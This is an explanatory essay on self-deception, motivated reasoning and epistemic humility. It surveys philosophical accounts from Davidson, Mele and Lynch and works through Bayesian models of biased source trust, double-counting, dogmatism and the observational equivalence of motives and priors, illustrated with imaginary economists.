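# Epistemic humility and self-deception in reasoning about contested evidence

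## What self-deception, biased reasoning and epistemic humility are

Self-deception is forming or keeping a belief against the weight of one's evidence because of a desire or emotion, without recognising that one is doing so. Epistemic humility is, roughly, the practice of being no surer of something than one has grounds to be. Both are old subjects. Plato thought nothing was worse than self-deception, because the deceiver is always with the victim, and Joseph Butler devoted a sermon to "self-deceit" in 1726. Today philosophers study both subjects in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief, and psychologists test how wishes and earlier opinions affect the way people weigh evidence.

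These concepts matter in disputes like this imaginary one. Two economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. They read the same ten studies, all of which have weaknesses. Five find job losses and five find none. Afterward, each economist is more confident in their original answer and has an explanation for the other's stubbornness. She attributes his to having defended his view in print, and he attributes hers to her work advising a trade union. At least one of them has become more confident in something false, but both may have reasoned well and wanted only the truth.

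### How far a study should move a belief

It helps to put numbers on belief. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The credence a person has before taking a piece of evidence into account is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. The evidence makes its contribution through the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem that bears the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects the three. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a credence of 75% becomes odds of 3 to 1:

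posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An economist who is undecided about whether minimum wages reduce employment has odds of 1 to 1. If she reads a study whose result is three times as probable if they do as if they do not, her odds become 3 to 1 and her credence 75%. A colleague who began at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and reads the study in the same way moves to 3 to 4, or about 43%. They still disagree, but both now think job losses more likely than they did before. In this simple model, different priors alone cannot move people's views in opposite directions. If one economist grows surer of job losses and the other surer that there are none, they must have assigned the studies combined likelihood ratios on opposite sides of 1.

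They may have good reasons for that, for instance if one of them knows more about the surveys behind the studies. But treating the studies slightly unevenly is enough to produce very different conclusions. Suppose the ten studies are independent, the five that found losses each deserve a ratio of 3, and the five that found none each deserve a ratio of 1/3. They cancel out, so an undecided reader should stay at 50%. A reader who finds a little more fault with the studies that found no losses, and counts each as 1/2 instead of 1/3, multiplies her odds by 1.5 five times, or about 7.6 in total, which moves her from 50% to 88%. A colleague who instead finds more fault with the studies that found losses, and counts each as 2 instead of 3, ends at 12%, though neither of them has dismissed any study.

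### Wanting to be right and wanting an answer

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the account of this unevenness that psychologists still start from. Critics in the 1970s had argued that every supposed demonstration of wishful bias could be explained by people drawing flattering conclusions because those conclusions fitted what they already believed. Kunda replied by asking how a wish could work through ordinary thinking. She distinguished accuracy goals, the wish to reach the correct conclusion whatever it is, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. People with an accuracy goal use the beliefs and rules of inference that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use those that seem most likely to produce the conclusion they want. Motivated reasoning, in the usual narrow sense, is reasoning shaped by a directional goal.

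*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer as separate goals, so a person may hold both strongly. Wanting to be accurate does not always improve reasoning. In a simulated murder trial that Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their verdict to others gave less undue weight to the evidence they read first, but only if they had this expectation before reading the evidence. In another study, the same expectation made people's predictions worse, because they thought harder and let irrelevant details dilute their predictions.

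Kunda's most important claim is that people draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. In doing so they maintain what she calls, borrowing a phrase from two colleagues, an "illusion of objectivity". They do not notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

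An earlier experiment of hers, described in the philosopher Alfred Mele's *Real Self-Deception* (1998), shows both the bias and its modest size. In it, 75 women and 86 men read an article alleging that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease linked to cancer. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced than light ones, which counts against the idea that coffee drinkers in general know something reassuring about coffee. When a version of the article described the hazard as minor, the gap between the two groups of women disappeared.

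Kunda thought that the wish to reach a particular conclusion worked mainly through memory, by making convenient facts and rules easier to recall, though she granted that the evidence for this was mostly indirect. Memory has since turned out to be the weaker part of her account. Hutmacher and colleagues report that people remember welcome information better, but that the effect is small and varies considerably between studies. The clearest evidence concerns how people judge new information.

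### Four things that are easy to confuse

Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, or merely the hypothesis one is testing. It can occur without any wish for a particular answer. In an experiment that Kunda cites, people read a long description of someone's behaviour and some days later judged whether that person would suit a job. Those asked about a job for an extravert recalled more extraverted behaviour, and those asked about a job for an introvert recalled more introverted behaviour, though nobody had a stake in the answer. Kunda suggested that motive may often affect only which question people ask. Someone who dislikes a study asks what is wrong with it, then looks for flaws because people ordinarily look for instances that fit the question.

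Wishful thinking is, at its simplest, believing something because one wishes it were true. Philosophers disagree about how it differs from self-deception. Some say that only self-deception is intentional. Mele suggests that the difference may lie in the evidence, since a wishful thinker may have encountered little evidence against his belief, whereas a self-deceiver believes despite the evidence he has.

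The imaginary economists can illustrate all four. An economist who has no preference about the answer, but looks up only the studies she remembers as agreeing with her, shows confirmation bias. One who spends three evenings scrutinising an unwelcome paper and twenty minutes on a welcome one, because he wants to have been right, is engaged in motivated reasoning. One who likes a policy and assumes, before reading much, that it does no harm is engaged in wishful thinking. And one is deceiving himself if the evidence he has now favours the other side, but he keeps his belief because he treats that evidence in a slanted way that he thinks is fair.

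The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) adds two refinements. First, according to an argument by the philosopher Richard Holton, a person who openly admits to ignoring data because they would spoil a cherished belief is wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived, since he makes no mistake about himself. Second, people can deceive themselves into believing things they don't want to be true. A jealous husband, for example, may convince himself on scant evidence that his wife is unfaithful. Philosophers call this "twisted" self-deception, and it is why the definition mentions emotion as well as desire.

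It is hard to tell whether motive or prior belief is shaping someone's reasoning, because people tend to want their existing beliefs to be true. A partisan who dismisses an unwelcome study may do so because he wants it to be wrong, or because he finds the result implausible. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, a problem called observational equivalence, and it takes specially designed experiments to tell them apart.

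### Two paradoxes

Philosophers have traditionally understood self-deception by analogy with lying to someone else. A liar knows that a statement is false and intentionally gets another person to believe it. Philosophers usually write p for the statement and not-p for its denial. Two difficulties follow if the liar and the victim are the same person.

The static paradox concerns the self-deceiver's state of mind. As deceiver he believes not-p, and as victim he believes p. It is hard to see how anyone could believe both at once in full awareness. The dynamic paradox concerns the process. A deceiver has to know what he is doing to carry out his plan, but a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it in advance. A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception in the strict sense is impossible.

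Someone can deceive himself intentionally without ever holding contradictory beliefs if he forgets the deception. In Mele's example, a forgetful prankster named Ike writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class on a day when he was not, expecting to forget that the entry is false. Weeks later he reads it and believes it. But hardly anybody deceives himself this way. For example, an author who persuades himself while reading a rejection letter that the referees missed the point has no time to forget a plan to deceive himself.

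### Davidson's divided mind

In *Problems of Rationality*, which includes his 1986 essay on self-deception, Davidson (2004) accepted that self-deceivers hold contradictory beliefs and tried to explain how they can. His example is a man who believes that he is bald and also believes that he is not. Davidson denied that anyone could believe the plain contradiction "I am bald and I am not bald", but a person can believe each statement without putting the two together. The case counts as self-deception because the painful belief helps to cause the comforting one, by giving the man a reason to look for evidence that he has a full head of hair.

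Davidson compared what he called "weakness of the warrant" to weakness of will, in which a person judges one action best and does another. In weakness of the warrant, a person judges that all his evidence together makes a hypothesis more probable than not, but still does not accept it. He breaks a rule he generally follows, which is to believe what all his evidence best supports. In self-deception, he also has a motive for the lapse and has helped bring it about.

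Merely missing the obvious is not self-deception. Davidson describes a morning in a Kenyan game park with a guide he took for a man, even though the guide had a high voice, wore a skirt and was called Helen. He says the assumption was stupid, but not a simple case of self-deception, because he had not considered the alternative and rejected it despite the evidence.

Davidson proposed that a boundary within the mind keeps the two conflicting beliefs apart. Other intentionalists, who hold that self-deceivers deceive themselves on purpose, went further and proposed that the deceiving part of the mind has its own beliefs and plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual objection that such partitions solve one puzzle by creating another. Many intentionalists themselves would prefer an explanation that uses only the mental divisions psychologists need for other purposes.

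Some psychologists believed they had found the contradictory beliefs in experiments. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices and found that some denied hearing their own voice while their skin showed the electrical response that usually accompanies recognising it. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had people hold an arm in cold water for as long as they could bear, told them that a change in tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, and then had them repeat the test. Most shifted in the favourable direction and denied having tried to. Mele's objections to both experiments are strong. A familiar voice may trigger a bodily reaction more easily than it produces a belief, and another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances. In the cold-water experiment, wanting a healthy heart could have changed how long people kept their arm in without their believing,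 at any level, that they were trying to change it. Mele argues that nobody has needed to assume contradictory beliefs to explain what people do, though he does not claim that such beliefs are impossible.

### Mele's answer: bias without a plan

Mele gave up the analogy with lying. In one ordinary sense, to deceive is simply to cause someone to believe what is false. Mele once told his son that his keys were on the desk, mistakenly believing that they were, and so deceived him without meaning to. Self-deception can be unintentional too, provided that the error comes from a motive and is no accident. On his account the following conditions are together enough for a person to deceive himself in acquiring a belief:

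1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant data, or data that seem relevant, in a way that some motive biases.
3. This treatment produces the belief by a normal causal route and not by a fluke.
4. The data in the person's possession at the time support the opposite belief better.

In 2012 he added two more conditions in response to critics: the person consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the belief is false, and they reached the belief by reflective reasoning that they wrongly take to be properly directed.

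Mele lists several ways a desire can bias how people handle evidence. A rejected author reads sound criticism as misunderstanding. A student in love takes a refusal as encouragement. A historian who hopes that Plato shared her opinion searches the texts for support and misses plain signs that he did not. None of them first believes the truth and then tries to hide it from themselves, so neither paradox arises. The historian's case also shows why Mele does not regard the fourth condition as strictly necessary. If her search was slanted enough, the evidence she found may favour her view.

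Intentionalists reply that people want many things to be true without deceiving themselves about them, and that an intention would explain why they deceive themselves in some cases and not others. Mele appeals instead to how much each kind of mistake would harm the person. A man who loves a brand of chocolate might hate to learn that exploited farmers grow the cocoa. If believing this would only take away a pleasure, and wrongly rejecting it would do him little harm, he will demand a lot of evidence against the brand. If he works for a fair-trade organisation, where he would lose his credibility by wrongly trusting the brand, he will demand much less, even though he likes the chocolate just as much. This explains when bias is more likely but does not predict every case. Intentionalists have the same gap, since they must explain why the intention forms on one occasion and not on another.

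Another worry about Mele's account is that it makes the self-deceiver a victim of his own brain. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, argues for a middle position. People do deceive themselves through their own intentional actions, but they typically intend to find any problems with the unwelcome evidence, which is a respectable aim. An economist who spends three evenings checking a paper that contradicts his view need not intend to mislead himself. His fault is partly that he never checks the paper that supports his view in the same way. This seems the most natural description of how scholars go wrong, and it leaves them responsible because they could have done otherwise.

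### The objection from tension

Critics of Mele say that he leaves out a familiar feature of self-deception, which is that part of the person seems to know the truth. For example, a student called Ellen insists that she is doing well in biology, yet never looks at her test results, hurries away when her teacher wants to talk to her and feels dread when she sees an email about her performance. Davidson can explain this easily, since on his view she still has the unwelcome belief and it is still active. Mele has to say that Ellen believes she is doing well but also suspects that she may not be. That suspicion, together with a strong wish to be doing well, would explain much of her behaviour.

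Lynch (2012), in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*, extended the reply by re-examining the coffee experiment. Kunda had asked people how convinced they were of the link between caffeine and disease, on a scale from 1 to 6, rather than whether they believed in it. The threatened women averaged about 3 and everyone else about 3.5. In a later replication on a nine-point scale, the averages were 5.6 and 6.72. So the wish typically lowered confidence modestly rather than turning belief into disbelief.

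Lynch therefore proposed that a self-deceiver often has an unwarranted degree of conviction rather than an outright false belief. The person wants p to be true, meets evidence that challenges it, handles that evidence in a biased way because of the wish, and ends up noticeably more confident of p than the evidence warrants. This can happen even if p is true. Lynch judges what is warranted by how confident impartial peers would be, meaning people of similar ability who have the same information and no stake in the matter. If they would be 90% sure that p is false and she is only 50% sure, she has deceived herself, although she believes neither p nor its negation outright.

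Tension is then expected, because someone who is half persuaded and cares about the answer will have nagging doubts and will hedge. A patient who is unsure of recovering may write a will and also book a summer holiday. Both acts make sense given that uncertainty, even if the evidence doesn't justify being uncertain. Davidson came close to this view when he remarked that self-deceivers are seldom certain of both propositions and more often lean one way and then the other. He and Lynch still disagree about awareness, since Davidson holds that self-deceivers realise their evidence as a whole favours the unwelcome conclusion, while Lynch holds that they need only see that some of it looks threatening.

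Lynch's proposal does not cover some cases of deeper conflict. Suppose a dying man tells everyone that he is well, but accepts a drug that would cure his disease and would harm a healthy person. Lynch argues that what people will risk is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say, so this man knows the truth and is avoiding it, which Lynch calls escapism. Some philosophers regard such cases as the purest self-deception, and the disagreement is partly about what "self-deception" means.

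The coffee figures support less than Lynch sometimes claims, because they are averages. A gap of half a point could mean that every threatened woman shifted her opinion slightly, or that a few rejected the article altogether while the rest read it fairly. Complete conviction does occur. In 2008 an Irish court sentenced a woman to six years in prison for conspiring to have her wealthy partner and his two sons killed, on evidence that included her emails with the hired killer. Lynch relates that the partner defended her in court, visited her in jail and paid private investigators to verify her story. He risked his money and his reputation on her innocence, so he passes the test of belief that the dying man fails.

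Even so, the shift from belief to degree of conviction is the most useful step in this debate for studying disputes about evidence, because it makes self-deception a form of overconfidence with a particular cause, and overconfidence can be measured. A weakness of the comparison with impartial peers is that the peers may share a bias of their own or start from different priors.

### Whether self-deception has a purpose

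False beliefs are usually a handicap, so biologists have wondered why evolution left people so prone to them. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively. People who believe their own story do not show the signs of lying that can give away a conscious liar. They avoid the mental effort of keeping two versions straight, and may escape punishment if the story proves false. They can also display more confidence than is justified, which has social advantages.

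The main objection to the evolutionary hypothesis is that there is little evidence for it and that people are poor at detecting lies anyway, so hiding the truth from oneself would bring small gains. Poor detection is not decisive, because people would also detect lies poorly if deceivers had already evolved to evade them. A second difficulty comes from the static paradox. If self-deceivers still hold the true belief unconsciously, as von Hippel and Trivers suppose, that belief might produce telltale signs, as it supposedly did in the voice experiments. Mele pointed out that the hypothesis would work better if self-deceivers did not hold the true belief at all. Other critics regard self-deception as a by-product of mental traits that evolved for other reasons. The narrower idea that having to persuade others makes people persuade themselves does not depend on the evolutionary claim, and experimenters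 have tested it directly.

### Epistemic humility

Epistemic humility is holding and stating beliefs with no more confidence than one's evidence and reliability warrant, and being ready to revise them. Reliability matters because people can misjudge evidence. An economist who learns that she has often misjudged a certain kind of study has a reason to be less sure of her current judgement of one, even if she can find no mistake in it. The definition includes stating beliefs because people who are privately aware of their uncertainty can still make sweeping claims in public. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure a related trait, intellectual humility, whose common core is recognising the limits of one's beliefs and knowledge.

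A person can be humble in this sense and still act decisively. An official who is 60% confident that a higher minimum wage will eliminate few jobs may have good reason to vote for it, because the decision depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. She is humble if she says she is 60% confident when asked and would notice figures that showed she was wrong, whether or not she delays the vote.

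Epistemic humility is also different from low self-esteem, because it concerns how far to trust one's judgement on a given question rather than one's worth. A confident and contented person may know that she is bad at remembering dates. Someone with little self-esteem may be certain, on slender evidence, that his colleagues despise him, which makes him overconfident in the same way as the jealous husband.

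Automatic doubt is hard to tell from humility because the two sound alike. But doubting a claim means giving more credence to its denial, since the two credences must add up to 100%. If the evidence warrants 95% confidence that a drug is harmful, someone who stays at 50% is also giving 50% credence to its being harmless, ten times what the evidence warrants. In the coffee experiment, the women who had the most to fear if the article was right were also the most sceptical of it, and someone who read only their answers might have thought they were being more careful than the other participants.

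## Formal models of when prior belief may discount evidence

Someone who feels well but whose thermometer reads 43°C is right to doubt the thermometer, because the reading conflicts with much else that she knows and thermometers sometimes break. So it can be reasonable to trust evidence less because it contradicts one's beliefs. Mathematical models of belief make it possible to calculate how much less. They also show that a wishful reasoner and an honest one can respond to evidence in exactly the same way.

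### Doubting the source

Two economists, Paul and Ruth, disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Paul is 80% confident that it does, and Ruth is 20% confident. Both read a report by an institute they have never heard of, which concludes that it does not. Beforehand, each gave the institute a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable institute would get a question like this right 90% of the time, while an unreliable one would be equally likely to report either answer, whatever the truth.

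The report is evidence about both the effect of minimum wages and the quality of the institute. Each economist can work out what to conclude by imagining 1,000 cases that match his or her opinions and counting those in which the institute reports no job losses.

| Cases with a report of no job losses | Paul | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Institute reliable, jobs are lost | 40 | 10 |
| Institute reliable, no jobs are lost | 90 | 360 |
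| Institute unreliable, jobs are lost | 200 | 50 |
| Institute unreliable, no jobs are lost | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 380 | 620 |

Jobs are lost in 240 of Paul's 380 cases, so his credence in job losses should fall from 80% to about 63%. Ruth's should fall from 20% to about 10%. They now also disagree about the institute, which is reliable in 34% of Paul's cases and 60% of Ruth's. Neither has made a mistake, and Paul has moved towards the conclusion he doubted. Their disagreement still looks like what psychologists call biased assimilation, in which people rate evidence as stronger because it agrees with their existing view.

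The report is equally strong evidence for both of them. If minimum wages cause job losses, the institute had a 30% chance of reporting that they do not, the average of 10% if it is reliable and 50% if it is unreliable. If minimum wages do not cause job losses, the chance was 70%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 7 to 3 in favour of no job losses.

*What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) argues against what the psychologist Jonathan Baron calls the neutral evidence principle, which says that equally strong evidence for and against a claim should leave people's beliefs unchanged, whatever those beliefs are. The paper argues that people with opposing views need not find a source equally reliable, and so need not give its reports equal weight. That conclusion does not follow if they had the same opinion of the source before it reported, as Paul and Ruth did.

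Paul and Ruth can move further apart after seeing the same evidence if they already trust its sources to different degrees. Suppose they had earlier read reports by two other institutes, Alder and Birch, about rent control, an unrelated question on which they were just as divided. Alder contradicted Paul and Birch agreed with him. By the same arithmetic, Paul now gives Alder a 34% chance of being reliable and Birch 60%, while Ruth gives Alder 60% and Birch 34%. Then Alder reports that minimum wages do not reduce employment, and Birch reports that they do. Paul's confidence that they do rises from 80% to 87%, and Ruth's falls from 20% to 13%. This is called attitude polarization, and here it involves neither a reasoning error nor wishful thinking. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia conclude from models of people with several connected beliefs that it helps to agree with someone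 on the background assumptions by which they weigh evidence before trying to persuade them.

Further evidence from the same source can correct this kind of distrust. Suppose the original institute publishes two more studies, each done independently of the others, and both find no job losses. Paul's credence falls to about 50% and then to 37%, while his trust in the institute recovers to 54%, because an institute that answered at random would probably not have given the same answer three times. He would learn much less if he thought that an unreliable institute would always report no losses, perhaps because a trade union paid for its work. His credence would then fall to about 70% after the first report, and the next two would hardly change it.

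Hahn and Harris cite a simulation by the philosopher Erik Olsson of how this might work in a population. The simulated people learned from the world and from one another, and adjusted their trust in each other over time. Most reached the truth, but some ended up believing something false and distrusting everyone who disagreed with them. A rule for trusting sources can therefore work well on average and still leave some people stuck in error.

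### Counting the same doubt twice

Paul can easily go wrong after reading the first report. Having concluded that the institute has only a 34% chance of being reliable, he may use that figure to reweigh the same report. His confidence that minimum wages cost jobs would then fall from 80% to about 70%, when it should fall to 63%. The 34% already reflects his confidence that minimum wages cost jobs, so using it to weigh the same report counts that confidence twice. He can properly use it when the institute publishes something on another subject.

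Although the gap is only seven points, this error is enough to make people polarize. Suppose two unfamiliar institutes report, one finding job losses and the other finding none. The reports cancel out, so Paul should stay at 80% and Ruth at 20%. If both economists double-count, Paul ends at 86% or 88% and Ruth at 12% or 14%, depending on which report each reads first. The mistake is tempting because each step feels like ordinary caution about a doubtful source.

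*The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) similarly describes confirmation bias as deriving the likelihood ratio from one's prior. Kahan points out that Bayes' theorem does not forbid this, since it covers only how to use a likelihood ratio, not how to arrive at one. But people who do it cannot correct a mistaken belief, even when given valid evidence against it. The example of Paul and Ruth shows that a person who has a low opinion of a source that has just contradicted him is not necessarily showing confirmation bias. He is biased if his prior has also changed how much weight he gives the report.

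### Ignoring evidence altogether

A more extreme way to protect a belief is to ignore all evidence against it, and the argument for doing so is surprisingly hard to fault. If I know that something is true, then any evidence against it must be misleading. I don't want to be misled, so I should ignore all such evidence. Saul Kripke presented this argument, now called the dogmatism paradox, in a lecture, and Gilbert Harman published the first discussion of it in 1973. People do reason this way. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, recalls C. S. Peirce's story of a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend said that Peirce already accepted the true doctrine, free trade, but was no expert in economics and so might be taken in by fallacies.

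Harman replies that evidence can destroy the knowledge that was supposed to justify ignoring it. Before I see the counterevidence, I may be justified in thinking that any such evidence would be misleading. Once I have seen it, I may no longer be justified in believing the original claim, and then I have no grounds for calling the evidence misleading. Paul, for example, can be 86% confident before the report arrives that the institute will not publish a correct report of no job losses, since he gives such a report a probability of 20% times 70%, or 14%. Once he sees a report of no job losses, he can be only 63% confident that it is incorrect.

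Under Bayes' rule, no finite likelihood ratio can change the mind of someone who starts at exactly 100%, which is a good reason to be completely certain of very few things. Someone who is almost certain can still change her mind, but may reasonably ignore some evidence. A physicist who throws away designs for perpetual motion machines unread is saving time sensibly, because reading them would almost never change her mind. But she isn't entitled to become more confident because of the designs she rejected unread.

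Kelly adds another objection. Suppose someone with no opinion consults two equally reliable authorities who disagree. If he becomes dogmatic as soon as he forms a belief, he will side with whichever authority he meets first, which might depend on whose office is closer to his home, and dismiss the other. Many philosophers hold that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it is reasonable to believe. Bayes' rule meets this requirement because multiplication gives the same result in any order, but the double-counting versions of Paul and Ruth violate it.

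### Searching harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence

Kelly doubts that dogmatism explains why people polarize in experiments. Dogmatists would pay less attention to unwelcome evidence, but the participants pay more, looking harder for mistakes in it and so finding more. People are also better at spotting a logical fallacy when they disbelieve its conclusion.

Someone who finds a mistake in a study, or another good explanation of its results, has a real reason to give it less weight, whatever led him to look for it. That is true even if the study would have persuaded him had he come to it with an open mind, which is why the practice looks suspicious. It is also sensible to spend more time on surprising results than on expected ones, as scientists do with anomalies. According to *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), Kelly defends this habit as practically rational. The habit doesn't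 break the rule about order either, because two people who read the same studies in different orders may examine different ones closely and find different flaws, and then they no longer have the same evidence.

The defence still requires people to allow for where they did not look. Suppose that a careful search exposes an unreliable institute 80% of the time and a quick reading only 20% of the time, and that neither ever makes a reliable one look unreliable. Paul reads two reports from unfamiliar institutes. He skims the welcome one, which finds job losses, and searches hard for faults in the unwelcome one, which finds no job losses. If he discovers that the second institute is unreliable, he should ignore its report, and his credence rises to 91%. If he finds no fault in either report, he should give the unwelcome one more weight because it passed a harder test. It deserves a likelihood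 ratio of 5, compared with 2.6 for the welcome one, so his credence should fall to about 68%.

A person who gives the two surviving reports equal weight discounts unwelcome work when he finds a fault in it but gives it no extra weight when he looks for faults and finds none. If Paul gives it the full extra weight it deserves for passing his search, searching unevenly gives him no reason to expect to become more confident. Averaged over everything he might find, weighted by how likely he thinks each outcome is, his final credence is 80%, the same as when he began. This does not settle whether he should also discount his conclusions because he might be biased in ways he cannot detect.

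That calculation assumes that people know how to interpret a failed search for flaws. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, argues that they often don't. Someone who finds a flaw can usually recognise it, but someone who finds nothing may be unsure whether the study is sound or they missed something. Dorst argues that when evidence is ambiguous in this way, each search in a series can be expected to make a person more accurate, even though the series predictably moves them in one direction. This is a real exception, but it doesn't excuse someone who knows they have only skimmed one side.

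### What an unbiased person would have done

To show that people are biased, a researcher has to know what unbiased people would have done. Hahn and Harris argue that in many studies, researchers rely on their intuition about this. They would reserve the word "bias" for systematic departures from accuracy, and they test the intuition by working out how perfectly rational people would respond.

Kahan imagines three Democrats and three Republicans who read a study of whether humans are the main cause of climate change. All six think the study favours that conclusion by 3 to 1, so none of them is treating it unfairly. But two of the Republicans had already read it and taken it into account, so their estimates of the probability that the conclusion is true do not change. The third Republican's estimate rises from 1% to 3%, while the Democrats' estimates rise from 33%, 67% and 91% to 60%, 86%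 and 97%. The gap between the parties' averages grows from 38 to 55 percentage points, and a researcher who did not know what each person had read would probably conclude that partisanship had distorted their reading.

Research on optimism provides the most detailed cases. People tend to say they are less likely than the average person to suffer misfortunes such as serious illness, and psychologists have long treated this as wishful thinking. If everyone knew the true rate of an illness and reasoned correctly, people's estimates of their own risk would average out to that rate, but most people could still correctly place themselves below it. Suppose 40% of people will get a disease, and half of them have a family history of it, compared with a fifth of those who will not get it. The 68% of people with no family history should put their own risk at about 29%, and the rest at 62.5%.

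Hahn and Harris show that the standard questionnaires can make rational people look optimistic. Many use a coarse scale, such as −3 to +3, that distorts probabilities. A sample may also include too few of the minority at high risk. And because of random error, people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events and underestimate the chance of common ones, which makes them appear optimistic about rare misfortunes. The same error would make them appear pessimistic about common misfortunes, and studies have found this pattern. It is hard to explain by wishful thinking, which should not be limited to rare events.

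A well-known series of experiments by Tali Sharot and colleagues has a related problem. The researchers asked people to estimate their own risk of various misfortunes, told them how common each one was, and asked again. People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. But the researchers counted news as good when the true rate was lower than the person's estimate of their own risk, and as bad when it was higher. Suppose a woman with no family history of the disease above wrongly thinks that 50% of people get it. She should put her own risk at about 38%. If she then hears that the true rate is 40%, the researchers classify this as bad news, because 40 is more than 38. But the disease is rarer than she thought, so she should lower her estimate to 29%. She appears to have become more optimistic after bad news, though her reasoning is correct. Hahn and Harris report simulations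 in which populations of rational people produce the "optimistic" pattern for this reason.

This does not show that the participants were rational, because a measure that registers optimism in people who have none cannot establish whether anyone else has it. Hahn and Harris accept that people may fail more exacting tests. In experiments from the 1960s, people judged which of two bags of coloured chips a sample had come from. They generally revised their beliefs in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' rule required. The criticism is also weaker against studies that calculate the correct answer for each participant, as some experiments on people's beliefs about their own intelligence have done.

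### Adding a wish to Bayes' rule

The models so far contain no wishes. Adding one is easiest in a version of Bayes' rule that uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + motive term

The motive term is positive for a person who wants to believe the hypothesis and negative for one who wants to believe that it is false. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, derives it by treating belief as a compromise. A person wants to hold pleasant beliefs but also wants to stay close to what the evidence supports. If q is the probability that the evidence warrants for each possibility, p is the probability the person adopts, and v is how much they like believing in that possibility, they choose p to maximise

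−D(p‖q) + Σ vᵢpᵢ

D is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

pᵢ = qᵢe^vᵢ / Σ qⱼe^vⱼ

The person multiplies each warranted probability by a number that is larger for more pleasant possibilities, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. With two hypotheses, the motive term is the difference between the two values of v.

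Bayes' rule updates a prior in the same way whether the prior came from evidence or from motive, which is a problem. Suppose the evidence Paul had before reading the institute's report warranted a credence of only 50%, but he had defended the job-loss view in print and wanted it to be right. A motive term of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, multiplies his odds by 4, so he says he is 80% confident. The report then multiplies his odds by 3/7, and he says 63%. An honest Paul, who starts at 80% because of other studies he has read, also goes to 63%. The two versions of Paul will continue to agree as they read the same further evidence.

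Andrew Little proved a general version of this result in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. In his model, anyone with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone with no such motive and a different prior who holds identical beliefs after any evidence. The motivated person's odds are the product of a prior, a likelihood ratio and a term for the motive, so multiplying the prior by the motive term gives the equivalent's prior.

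The equivalence extends to connected beliefs. The wishful Paul and the honest Paul both rate the institute's chance of being reliable at 34%. The wishful Paul has no wish about the institute, but without his wish about minimum wages he would have left that chance at 50%. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* studies such effects, including how wanting to think well of a politician can change what someone believes about the newspapers that report on him. A wish can also make belief less responsive to evidence. The report would have moved an unbiased Paul down 20 points, from 50% to 30%, but it moves the wishful Paul down only 17, and the difference grows with stronger wishes. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) finds both effects in a model of elections, where voters with different preferences hold different beliefs and an official's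 performance affects those beliefs less.

If Little's model is right, a researcher cannot detect motivated reasoning by comparing how people with different politics or starting beliefs respond to information, though this is one of the most common kinds of evidence for it. A common defence also fails, because showing that some prior would make people's responses rational does not show that they had no motive. Checking beliefs against the facts might show that the wishful Paul is too confident, but it would not settle the matter, because an honest person with a badly chosen prior would be just as inaccurate.

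Druckman and McGrath (2018) explain in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* why it still matters in practice whether a motive is at work. Someone who rejects a report on climate change because she has little faith in scientists might listen to a source she found credible. Someone protecting a belief would need a different motive, or a way to accept the report without giving up what she cares about.

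Little's proof assumes that the motive attaches to the hypothesis itself and stays the same as evidence comes in, which may not hold. If some information changes what a person wants to believe, or if that desire affects the weight they give to particular pieces of evidence, the motivated person and the double may form different beliefs. Michael Thaler has designed experiments that look for such differences, as have Little and Nunnari (2025) in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*

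### Belief as an unconscious bet

*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) offers a different model, in which wishes influence the choice of what to believe rather than acting like a prior. The mind first uses Bayes' rule unconsciously to work out how probable each hypothesis is. It then chooses which one to believe by weighing the consequences of believing each if it were true and if it were false. The mathematician Blaise Pascal recommended belief in God on similar grounds, since a believer had so much to gain if God existed. Rigoli suggests that people already form beliefs this way without knowing it.

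In his example, a person's evidence gives a probability of 0.2 that the climate is changing dramatically. Believing in climate change is worth 10 to them if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If denying climate change has an expected value of 2, the person consciously believes in climate change, although they unconsciously judge it improbable. Their confidence is the difference between the two expected values, 1.6. Because this number is not a probability, it would be hard to compare with how often such beliefs turn out to be true.

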